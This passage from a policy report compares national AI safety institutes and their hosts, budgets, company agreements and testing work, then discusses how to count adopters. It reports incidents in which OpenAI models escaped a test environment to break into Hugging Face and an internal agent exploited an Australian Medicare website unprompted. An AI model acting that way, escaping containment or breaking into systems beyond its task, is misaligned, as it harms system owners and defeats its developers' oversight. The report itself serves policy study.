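The host's influence on priorities is harder to prove. Hiramoto had directed data strategy at the Digital Agency before he joined the IPA, and the institute has since produced a guidebook on data quality and set up a working group on it. But the government had already asked developers to check their training data in its AI guidelines for business. The institute gives that as its reason for the work, so it might have taken up the subject under any host. On Singapore, CFG was concerned that a centre with a wider remit has to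 balance safety against innovation and AI adoption, which were among the Singapore centre's purposes from the start.

The South Korean institute's independence is in question because the science ministry that oversees it also leads the programme to build the Korean foundation models it tests. According to 이, people in the industry suspect that the institute held back its results partly because they would have exposed the gap between Korean and foreign models. This is unproven, and companies may also have asked for secrecy. A fair test of the suspicion will be whether the institute, under the new publication policy, releases poor results for a Korean model under its own name.

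Germany, a later adopter, has faced the same choice. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) argue for setting up the institute as a GmbH, a limited company, and discuss this legal form together with pay and flexibility.

### Borrowed methods and local tests

Japan borrowed most visibly from the US. In January 2024, before Japan's institute existed, Japanese officials began a "crosswalk" with NIST, which compared the terms and concepts in Japan's guidelines for business with those in the American risk management framework. The institute published the results in April and September 2024 and based two guides partly on them, one on what to evaluate and one on red-teaming. It also translated the NIST framework into Japanese and checked the wording with the US government. In May 2024 it published a survey of American policy that described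 the US institute and its consortium. The survey is good evidence that Japan studied the American design, but it came out three months after Japan's own institute opened.

Unlike the British programme, the guides are meant for companies that develop or provide AI systems, many of which will never train a frontier model. The institute's definition of AI safety is correspondingly broad and includes fairness, privacy and transparency. In September 2025 it released a free testing tool so that companies could apply the guides without writing their own test questions. More than 30 organisations have joined its working group on business uses, which has branches for healthcare and robotics. In March 2026 the institute released a manual for companies that want to appoint a chief AI officer. These activities resemble the American consortium's work more than the British testing team's.

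Evaluations were still partly an expectation for Japan's institute when IAPS described them as central to the early institutes' work in 2024. In March 2026 the institute still listed in-house evaluation among its future aims, and it planned to start building a test environment that could later be used to examine the misuse of frontier models. By July its organisation chart showed a team for evaluation and research.

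Korea's programme is closer to the British one. In *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다*, 정 (2026) describes a visit to the institute, which was testing the newest models for dangerous abilities in cyber security, national security and autonomous action. Kim wants to go beyond separate security puzzles and observe whether a model can find a weakness, enter a system and reach a goal. Such tests take longer and need much more computing power.

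All three institutes have added tests of language and culture, which the founding plans in London and Washington did not emphasise. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but comply with the same request in Korean, and Kim therefore argues that scores from abroad are not enough to judge how a system will behave in Korea. In November 2024 Singapore held a red-teaming challenge on multilingual and multicultural AI. Japan's National Institute of Informatics and two Japanese universities took part. Later that month, Japan and Singapore co-chaired the session on multilingual testing at the Network's first meeting.

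These tests let smaller institutes help the larger ones, which would struggle to judge Korean or Japanese answers without native speakers. They have also led to work that doesn't involve Britain or the United States. Besides the Korean test with Singapore, the Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that about 30 people attended.

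### Korea's agreements with AI companies

Test questions in Korean are of limited use before a model's release if the developer doesn't supply the model. In 2026 Korea tried to address this through agreements with three leading AI companies. The science ministry signed the first, with Google DeepMind, in April, and the two sides are using it to discuss safety frameworks and testing methods.

OpenAI signed an agreement with the institute on 17 June. The two agreed to share knowledge about evaluating models in high-risk fields and to exchange technical information for tests that reflect Korean language and society. They also plan to run joint safety tests with the institute's Korean benchmark data, including tests for hallucinations, which are false statements that models present as fact. According to 박, it was OpenAI's fourth agreement with a national institute, after those with the US, the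 UK and Japan. It extended a wider agreement that OpenAI and the ministry had made in October 2025.

The ministry itself signed the agreement with Anthropic a day later. 박 (2026), in *과기정통부-앤트로픽, AI 안전·사이버 보안 업무협약 체결*, traces the agreement to a meeting between Korea's deputy prime minister and Anthropic's chief executive at the AI summit in India in February. The agreement covers the effect of AI on cyber attack and defence, the risk of misuse in Korean, and red-teaming of autonomous agents. The ministry and Anthropic also plan to share information quickly about threats and about weaknesses in particular industries. The institute would carry out the model and agent tests with Anthropic, but the ministry committed only to "actively pursue" that cooperation.

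Japan and Singapore have made arrangements similar to Korea's. The Japanese institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025. Singapore's IMDA signed one with Microsoft in June 2026, which also involves the Singaporean institute. TechNode Global reports that the Microsoft memorandum covers research on agents and multilingual safety, and that the partners will explore a framework for trusted access to frontier models.

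The reported terms of the two June agreements in Korea do not include a right to test models before release. Five months later, Kim still named access as the main problem his institute had to solve. He said companies do not invite an institute to test a model just because the institute wants to, and he expected to need diplomacy and new rules as well as better tests. He also hopes to align Korean methods with those of other countries, so that a company tested in Korea does not have to repeat similar tests abroad.

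## Later and different forms in the EU, Canada, France, India, Kenya and Australia

The European Union's AI Office can require an AI company to give it access to a model, which South Korea's institute cannot do. By contrast, Canada mainly wanted to fund research, France to combine existing agencies, and India to support its own AI development. Kenya belongs to the Network, but there is no clear evidence that it has its own institute. Australia joined the Network in 2024, announced an institute in November 2025 and now plans a separate regulator.

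| | Date | Host | Money | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | May 2024 | European Commission | €46.5 million to start | Enforcing the AI Act |
| Canada | November 2024 | Federal innovation department | C$50 million over five years | Funding research |
| France | January 2025 | Several existing agencies | Unclear | Combining their expertise |
| India | January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, under the IT ministry | Unclear | Research for Indian conditions |
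| Kenya | Network member since 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Australia | November 2025 | Federal industry department | A$29.8 million over four years | Testing models and advising government |

### The EU's regulator with a safety unit

The European Commission presented the AI Office on 29 May 2024 as part of its own administration. Eunews (2024) reported that the office would start work on 16 June. The Commission had designed it to implement the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. According to CFG, the Commission added the duties of a safety institute only when governments announced the network at Seoul.

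CFG concluded in 2024 that the EU AI Office was not really a safety institute, partly because of its regulatory powers. The office also had the widest remit in the network and started slowly. The UK institute published its first progress report after 81 days, whereas the AI Office still had no chief scientist or head of its safety unit after 104 days. CFG suggested that a new scientific body might assess risks better and let the office concentrate on the law.

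The office had grown to more than 100 experts a year after its launch, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, and the European Commission later reported more than 125 staff. Only one of its six units works on AI safety. The others cover regulation, innovation policy, robotics, health and the use of AI for social good.

Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had enough technical staff to enforce its rules on advanced models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower figure for the evaluation unit. Both figures are close to the 34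 evaluation staff that the Korean newspaper 이데일리 counted in the US, and far below the 200 it counted in the UK.

The office's legal powers arrived in stages. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products, have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could not enforce them. 高雅 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, sets out the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026:

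- Article 91 lets the office demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and obtain access to it where necessary.
- Article 93 lets it order a company to correct a problem, and the office can go as far as having a model taken off the market.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which the British and American institutes do only with the developer's consent.

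The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were not as simple as their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

The office has also set up ways to get information from sources other than the developer. Anyone can report a suspected breach of the rules within its remit. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain about its developer, and people who work with an AI company can report wrongdoing confidentially. Institutes that rely on voluntary agreements usually get their information about a model from the company that made it.

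The office still has to look for good information. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post and urged the office to use its powers more actively. The break-in happened before those powers took effect, so it is weak evidence of how the office will use them.

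CFG's complaint about staffing is now much weaker, but its worry about the office's double role still applies, because companies may voluntarily share less with an office that can fine them. The EU has accepted this risk so that it can require companies to cooperate.

### Research money in Canada and shared expertise in France

Canada launched its institute on 12 November 2024, inside the federal department for innovation, science and economic development. In the 2024 federal budget, the government had promised it C$50 million over five years. CFG called this funding modest but stable compared with that of the American institute, which depended on yearly decisions by Congress.

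Much of the Canadian work happens outside the department. CIFAR, a Canadian research funder, runs a programme for independent researchers. The National Research Council, the government's research agency, carries out projects that reflect government priorities. Canada already had strong university AI groups, so it could start research without first hiring a large team.

Research grants can produce better tests and a better understanding of how models fail, but they are less useful when a minister needs advice within days on a model about to be released. Developers also have more reason to worry about confidentiality when the testers are spread across universities. Canada's institute can deal with this through the research council, but its budget of C$10 million a year leaves little for a large testing team on top of the grants.

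France had an evaluation body before it had an institute. CFG dates the country's AI Evaluation Center to July 2024 and says the organisations behind it were Inria, the national research institute for computer science, and LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and product testing. They planned to develop new tests, provide the equipment to run them and hold regular evaluation campaigns.

On 31 January 2025 the French government announced INESIA, a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. It brings together Inria, LNE, the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, and PEReN, a government team that provides technical expertise on digital platforms. The secretariat for defence and national security leads the institute jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise.

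The government did not create a new legal entity for INESIA, so the member organisations remain the employers and keep their own budgets, much as the IPA does for Japan's secretariat. France gets specialists in measurement, security and computer science without recruiting them, and the security secretariat's role makes it easier to handle secret information. But INESIA has to compete for its members' time, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the work the members would have done anyway.

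### India's institute and its development aims

On 30 January 2025, one day before the French announcement, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute along with plans to provide cheap computing power and develop Indian foundation models. The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that also funds computing power, data sets, training and start-ups.

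India's institute has a hub-and-spoke structure, in which a small central body sets the direction and coordinates the work while universities and other partners do much of the research. The structure resembles Canada's, but the purpose is different. The Indian government wants methods that suit the country's data, many languages and social conditions, and it treats safety as one part of a programme to build and spread AI.

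A wide group of partners suits this aim, because no single laboratory could cover so many languages and uses. But work on bias in a public service or on detecting deepfakes calls for different skills from testing whether a frontier model can help with a cyber attack. The number of partners or projects is therefore a poor measure of the institute's ability to do such testing. India was not a founding member of the Network either, so its institute did not begin as a way to join that group.

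### Kenya's membership and Germany's late start

Unlike India, Kenya was a founding member of the Network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and it was the only member from Africa. It was not part of the original agreement at Seoul, according to CFG's account of who joined.

There is no clear public evidence that Kenya has an institute with its own host, budget or testing staff, or of which office regularly represents it in the Network. Kenya may have a small team that has published little, or officials may attend on behalf of a ministry. Membership alone doesn't show that Kenya has an institute, because the Network also admitted government offices that were not called safety institutes.

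Kenya can benefit from its seat in the Network without having an institute. Its officials can hear about new risks and test methods early, and they can object if the Network develops tests that work badly in African languages. The other members also benefit from Kenya's membership, since a network of only rich countries would find it harder to present its methods as international.

Germany and Italy joined the Seoul agreement but were not founding members of the Network. Germany has since moved to set up an AI safety and security institute, the clearest new case after Australia's. The 2026 debate over the institute's legal form suggests that its design was still undecided two years after Seoul.

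### Australia's year in the Network without an institute

Australia signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024 and became a founding member of the Network later that year. It had no institute at the time, but officials and researchers were working on the subject. Australia's AI Safety Institute now lists joint tests that Australian researchers contributed to, covering foundation models, AI in different languages and the risks from AI agents. The government also announced an advisory body on AI in 2024, which people expected to develop mandatory rules. According to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*, the institute replaced that body.

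Internal papers released under Australia's freedom of information law show in unusual detail how the institute began, though many passages are blacked out. They appear in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026). A senior official approved a briefing for ministers on 24 November 2025, the day before the institute was publicly announced. The briefing presented the institute as a way to reaffirm the commitments to international cooperation that Australia had made at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. The institute was also a central part of the National AI Plan, due a week later.

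Parts of the institute already existed, including some risk monitoring and the team that dealt with the Network. Officials still had to hire technical staff and buy computer systems. They expected to be able to test frontier models themselves by 30 April 2026, about five months after the announcement.

In Ayres and Charlton's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, the two responsible ministers promised that the institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". The department's briefing of February 2026 was much more modest. The institute was "not a compliance or enforcement body", had no statutory powers and would not advise the public. It would be a branch of the department's division for technology and digital policy, with four teams:

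- The emerging risks team follows new developments in AI and the harm that AI causes.
- The technical evaluation team tests advanced systems and does safety research.
- The risk advisory team advises agencies and regulators, and works with outside experts and the intelligence services.
- The regulatory engagement team handles requests from other parts of government and checks what regulators have done about known risks.

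Only one of the Australian institute's four teams tests models. The others exist largely because Australia wanted to rely on its existing regulators in areas such as privacy, consumer protection and online safety, and those regulators needed somebody to explain the technology. A separate body, the National AI Centre, turns the institute's findings into guidance for businesses and the public.

The Australian government gave the institute A$29.8 million over four years, an average of about A$7.5 million a year, with A$3.5 million in the first year. From 2029–30, the institute gets A$7.9 million a year. At a Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock compared the institute's funding with the British and Canadian budgets, which Dudley-Nicholson gives as $120 million a year and $50 million over five years respectively. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, replied that the institute would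 grow stronger over time and that the government was setting it up "much like the UK and Canadian safety institutes", inside the relevant department.

The institute was fully operational by July, according to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026). It has its own technical specialists and has signed memorandums with frontier AI companies. It also works with the national science agency, CSIRO, and with the Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for cyber security.

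### The Medicare breach

The Australian government did not want an AI regulator at this stage. MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026) reports a May speech in which Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, argued against a single regulator because AI would be part of "every single part of our economy". In July he still wanted every relevant agency to deal with AI safety in its own field.

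By then an OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website, though nobody in the government knew. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to obtain non-public data from a national health agency. It then turned to a website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

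OpenAI later explained that the agent had found a way to make the website's server carry out its instructions without an account or password. The agent read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, compared the data to something behind a fence that was not especially high. He was worried that the agent had climbed the fence without anyone asking it to, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

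| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare statistics website |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the website |
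| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute have learned of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |

OpenAI and the government both contributed to the delay. OpenAI found the incident only through a review of billions of test and training runs, and then took about four weeks to report it by email. The email went to a general inbox at another agency, and the institute heard about it nine days later. As a specialist body, the institute could have judged the report quickly.

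The case also shows a gap in pre-release testing. The agent was already working inside the company and could reach the internet, so even a thorough test shortly before release would have come too late to prevent any damage it did during development.

### Australia's plan for a regulator

On 10 November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator. He also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review the government had ordered after the breach. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the new rules would apply to every frontier AI company wanting to operate in Australia. Companies would have to keep their models secure throughout development and use, manage serious risks and quickly tell the government when a model acts against its developer's intentions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, adds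 that they would have to publish their safety plans and let outside experts test their systems.

In July the Australian government created an Office of AI in the prime minister's department, a third body with a similar name to the institute and the planned regulator. Its task, according to *AI in Australia's interests* by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, is to put a new set of national AI standards into effect. At that point the standards mostly covered the electricity and water that data centres use, and the protection of writers and artists. The government now wants to add the safety rules to them, and plans to pass the law in 2027.

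| | AI Safety Institute | Office of AI | Planned regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2025 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| Place in government | Industry department | Prime minister's department | Not yet clear |
| Job | Tests models and advises agencies | Coordinates the national AI standards | Enforces the safety rules |
| Penalties for companies | None | None announced | Fines, once the law allows them |

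The institute would keep its role as tester. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the institute would carry out the independent assessments, while the regulator could punish companies that refuse them. This would give the institute much stronger access to models without making it an enforcement body. The review also calls for it to work more closely with the cyber agencies. Tony Burke, the minister for cyber security, said that AI had cut the time needed to exploit a software flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours.

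The breach is the best explanation for the government's change of mind. Charlton had defended the opposite policy only months earlier, and ministers presented the regulator as a response to the breach. It does less to explain the institute, which was almost a year old by then, or the standards, which the government had already promised to make law.

The government has not said how large the plan's fines would be, and it has kept the full review secret, citing national security. The review also proposed a new offence for AI companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm, but ministers have so far agreed only to consider changes to the criminal law. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law.

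The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models. The government set the institute's budget when testing was voluntary and the institute mainly gave advice. If every frontier company has to accept independent tests, a single technical team will have far more to do. Keeping the tester separate from the regulator may help the tester stay on better terms with companies than the EU's AI Office can, but companies will still know that a bad result could reach the regulator, which issues the fines.

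## China's association instead of a government institute

China presented its counterpart to the AI safety institutes on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is not a new government body. It brings together eight existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
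- three research institutes: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT and CCID, two research bodies under the industry ministry

Days before the launch, DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) found a website on which the association offered to represent China "in dialogue and collaboration" with similar bodies abroad. The summit's list of side events called the association "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". The organisers' report on the launch, the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), makes the same claim and says the government supports the association.

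The Chinese name, which means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", puts development before safety. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, suggests that the English name may put safety first to suit foreign readers. But the organisers' report uses both orders in English, so the difference may just be carelessness.

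In a document for the launch, the association proposed making the United Nations the central platform for AI governance, with safety institutes sharing methods and discussing common risks. It also called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could threaten human existence. France and India had not mentioned loss of control over AI when they announced their institutes less than two weeks earlier. The risks the Chinese association discussed were therefore closer than theirs to those discussed by the first institutes, although it was not a government institute.

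### How a group of experts built it

Singer, Elmgren and Guest credit the association to a small group of well-connected experts, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, does not appear on the association's website but became its main public advocate. All three work at Tsinghua, and the association uses the university's address and telephone number.

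Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since the late 2010s. In 2023 several signed international statements on these risks, and China sent a delegation to Bletchley. According to Singer and colleagues, the new British and American institutes made these experts want one of their own. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea after the American professor Max Tegmark commented on it. A month later, the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety. Some experts took this as a sign of support, though the leaders did not say which risks they meant.

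Several groups then competed to become China's institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he showed the United Nations a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to an institute.

Researchers had good reason to doubt that China already had an equivalent. By September 2024 a website was using the Chinese name that the association later took, but DigiChina notes that the site named no people or organisations. DigiChina does not say who ran it. In late October and early November, Chinese and foreign experts in Beijing were still saying that China had not announced its counterpart. Zeng also leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which works for the city. The association lists Zeng as an expert, but the institute is not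 a member.

Singer and colleagues believe that the experts are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the leadership probably backed the association mainly as a "passport" to international discussions. Backing a coalition also let leaders avoid choosing among rival institutions and decide later who should oversee frontier models. The evidence on the leaders' motives is indirect, and some of it suggests real concern. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI that warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring and emergency response.

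### How it differs from a government institute

| | UK institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Test models, research safety, inform government | Represent China abroad, advise government |
| Place in the state | Inside the technology ministry | Formally outside government |
| Staff and money | Its own staff and a public budget | No known staff or budget of its own in 2025 |
| Testing | Runs its own tests, some before release | Members test models separately |
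| Speaking for the state | Through its ministry | Says it represents China, but its authority is unclear |

Later in 2025, in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the same three experts reported that the association still had no dedicated staff, separate budget or Chinese-language website. They also reported that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's powerful economic planning agency, had publicly confirmed that the government backs the association. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan says that he and others were told the association is under the NDRC.

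Some members already do the technical work of an institute. CAICT's testing platform, Fangsheng, checks models for violent content, gender bias and offences against "public order and morality", which the Chinese state may interpret differently from a British tester. The Shanghai AI Laboratory helped create SALAD-Bench, which covers chemical, biological and cyber weapons. In 2025 the laboratory and Beijing-based Concordia AI assessed the frontier risks of Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software.

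The association has done a little domestic work. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments similar to those AI companies had made at Seoul. The following summer, the association reissued them with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek, the best-known signatory of the first version, was not a signatory of the second.

The association's authority to speak for the state is the hardest point to judge. A British minister signed the UK institute's agreement with its American partner, and the institute that had to carry it out was part of her department. Fu and Xue can explain Chinese views with some authority, but there is no public evidence that the association can commit a ministry to anything.

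### Why China did not copy the model

One possible reason is that Chinese organizations were already doing the work. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest (2024) searched public sources for government-linked bodies similar to the first institutes and recommended five as partners, including CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and TC260, a national standards committee. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, also requires companies to register AI models and test them before release. The British and American institutes have no such power, though the Chinese rules were mainly meant to control political content.

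This may explain why China did not build another laboratory, but the United States also had capable agencies and still created a named institute. The existing Chinese bodies also did not fill the role completely. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, written after an American executive order of June 2026, found that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator".

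Domestic rivalry better explains why China formed an association. If several institutions want to be the national institute, an association can give most of them a share of the title. Sheehan was told that parts of the bureaucracy competed for control of the new body in 2024, which agrees with the Carnegie account of rival bids. But Sheehan commented on a draft of the Carnegie paper, so the two accounts may share sources. Rivalry also doesn't explain the missing budget. Canada divided its work among several institutions too, but gave them C$50 million.

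The government may have wanted to take part in international discussions of AI safety without committing itself to act. A body with its own testers might find dangerous abilities in a Chinese model, and officials would then have to decide what to do about them. The association can discuss red lines with other countries without putting officials in that position. Singer and colleagues favour this explanation along with rivalry, and it fits the lack of staff. But the British institute cannot impose rules on companies either, so China could have set up a testing body without binding its developers.

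China's emphasis on economic development certainly affected the association's name and perhaps its membership. CCID has little background in AI safety but coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest it may have been included to balance the members who worry about safety. Even TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls promoting AI innovation and development the first priority. But India and Japan also want to develop AI quickly, and both called their bodies safety institutes.

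The last explanation is China's exclusion from the Network. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which supported an "internationally inclusive" research network, but it did not join the signatories at Seoul who agreed to build one. It was also not one of the ten founding members in November 2024, although individual Chinese experts attended some of the meetings in San Francisco. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts in AI policy had told China that it needed an institute even to be considered for an invitation.

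DigiChina reports several guesses about China's absence. The bureaucracy may have moved too slowly, or the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners. Chinese officials may also have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited. The last guess would help explain the choice of an association, since a loose group would cause little embarrassment if no invitation came. But if China had mainly wanted membership, copying the existing institutes more closely would have given it a better chance.

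The most likely explanation for China's choice of an association is a combination of domestic rivalry and a wish to take part internationally without committing much. NDRC papers from the autumn of 2024 could confirm or refute this, especially if they compared the association with a single institute and gave reasons for rejecting the institute.

### What China's choice says about diffusion

China is a useful test of the common-shock explanation because it responded to ChatGPT without creating an institute. It issued rules on generative AI in July 2023, had an existing regulator enforce them, and gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy. Interest in a counterpart to other countries' institutes grew only after the Bletchley summit, which suggests that other governments' choices mattered.

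The case is also evidence of a limited form of emulation. China rejected the institutes' form and changed the name, but still told foreigners that it had an equivalent. It launched the association at a summit and built the website in English. China seems to have felt pressure to have a counterpart, at least for dealings with other countries. Xue gave a domestic reason at the launch, saying the association would help carry out China's own 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

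Singer and colleagues compare the association's structure with those of the Canadian, French and Indian institutes. China probably did not copy the French and Indian institutes, because France and India announced them only a week before DigiChina described the association's website. Canada's came in November 2024, late in the Chinese debate. Similar rivalries among existing institutions could have led these governments to similar designs.

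The association's purpose is better evidence of coordination than its origin. A body whose main job is to talk to foreign institutes would have little reason to exist without them. But China did not join the Seoul agreement, so it was not carrying out a joint promise. If Sheehan is right, the Network influenced China from outside by setting a condition for entry. This is not strong evidence of coercion, since Sheehan does not say that the foreign contacts represented a government that wanted China to have an institute. Competition for influence over AI rules may have played a part, but none of these accounts mentions a wish to attract investment.

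The evidence of learning from abroad comes mainly from the laboratories. Researchers in Shanghai used Inspect, which shows that a British method reached China, but not that results from London persuaded the leadership to support an association.

Whether China counts as an adopter at all depends on whether the definition requires the body itself to test models.

### Outside the Network in 2026

The main argument for admitting China is that Chinese companies are among the leading developers of open models, which anyone can download, so a dangerous flaw in one would quickly affect other countries. Opponents worry that technical exchanges could help China improve military or cyber capabilities. In March 2025 the US put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from supplying it with technology. AI Frontiers expects the listing to discourage contact, even though it does not forbid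 conversation. Other governments can deal with the association's members directly, as Singapore did when it worked with BAAI on red-teaming.

The association held a closed workshop in Shanghai on 18 July 2026 on testing frontier models. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports more than 70 attendees, including members of delegations from Britain, the US, Singapore, South Korea and India. It does not specify whether any of them worked for an AI safety institute, or mention the Network. The association now says it will advance evaluation research as well as dialogue, but the technical work presented that evening came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory.

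Two days before the workshop, China founded a much larger group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that it has its headquarters in Shanghai and 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. The organization gives China another place to shape AI governance, but it can't replace contact with the institutes that test American models.

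Within China, new work on testing has gone to other bodies. On 29 June the State Council called for better rules on testing and certification, which Trivium China interpreted as preparation for controlling model releases in *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026). Two weeks later the industry ministry started building a safety benchmark, according to Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026). A research centre under the ministry recruited companies and experts because it considered existing frameworks inadequate. Zeng's Beijing institute also continued its own programme on frontier risks, with a committee of the World Internet Conference (2026). The rivalry of 2024 seems to have continued after the association was formed.

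Outsiders still learn little about the results of Chinese tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine had results published by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested the others privately.

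China and the US held their first AI dialogue under their new agreement in September 2026, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that the two countries had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. These subjects are close to what the association was created to discuss, but the governments are handling them through economic officials. Before the talks, Sheehan had recommended the NDRC as a possible leader of the Chinese delegation. He had also recommended the Cyberspace Administration for discussions of mandatory testing, because it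 already runs such tests.

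## Deciding which countries count as adopters, and from what date

Published 2024 counts of AI safety institutes range from three to nine. IAPS put three bodies in its "first wave" but listed seven jurisdictions with something similar. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, counted four institutes plus an EU office with a safety unit. In November, TIME reported that nine countries in the Network had institutes, including Kenya and Australia. The counts differ partly because new institutes opened during the year and partly because the sources define an institute differently.

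Researchers have to decide which countries count as adopters, and from what date, before they compare explanations for the spread, because the choice affects the result. They need written rules that two people could apply separately to the same documents. The rules should cover the unit of analysis, what counts as adoption, how to date it, and what to do when a body changes or closes.

### Countries or jurisdictions

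The EU's AI Office makes it awkward to count adopters by country. Under the main rule recommended below, there are ten adopters, including the EU and France. A study that counted only countries could ignore the office, which leaves nine adopters, or credit it to all 27 member states, which gives 35.

It is better to count jurisdictions, meaning national governments plus the EU as a single unit. A member state then counts only if its own government has set up its own body, as France has. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) notes that Germany and Italy take part in the Network through the EU, but the EU's AI Office does not make either country an adopter. France and the EU are not fully independent cases, so a careful study would repeat its analysis without one of them. City bodies, such as Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing, don't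 count.

The list also has to include governments that did not adopt. The 14 jurisdictions coded here all founded something, joined the Network or signed the Seoul statement, so they can't show how common adoption is worldwide. A fuller list would include countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which Adan, Guest and Araujo describe as close to the frontier of AI development but outside the Network.

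### Four tests of adoption

The simplest test is whether a government calls the body an AI safety institute. A government that uses this name is publicly identifying the body as one of a known type, and coders will rarely disagree about the name. But the test misses France and the EU, which test models under other names. Names also change. Only six bodies would pass under the names in use in late 2026, and the UK and the US would both fail. Coders using this test should therefore use the name each body had when it was founded.

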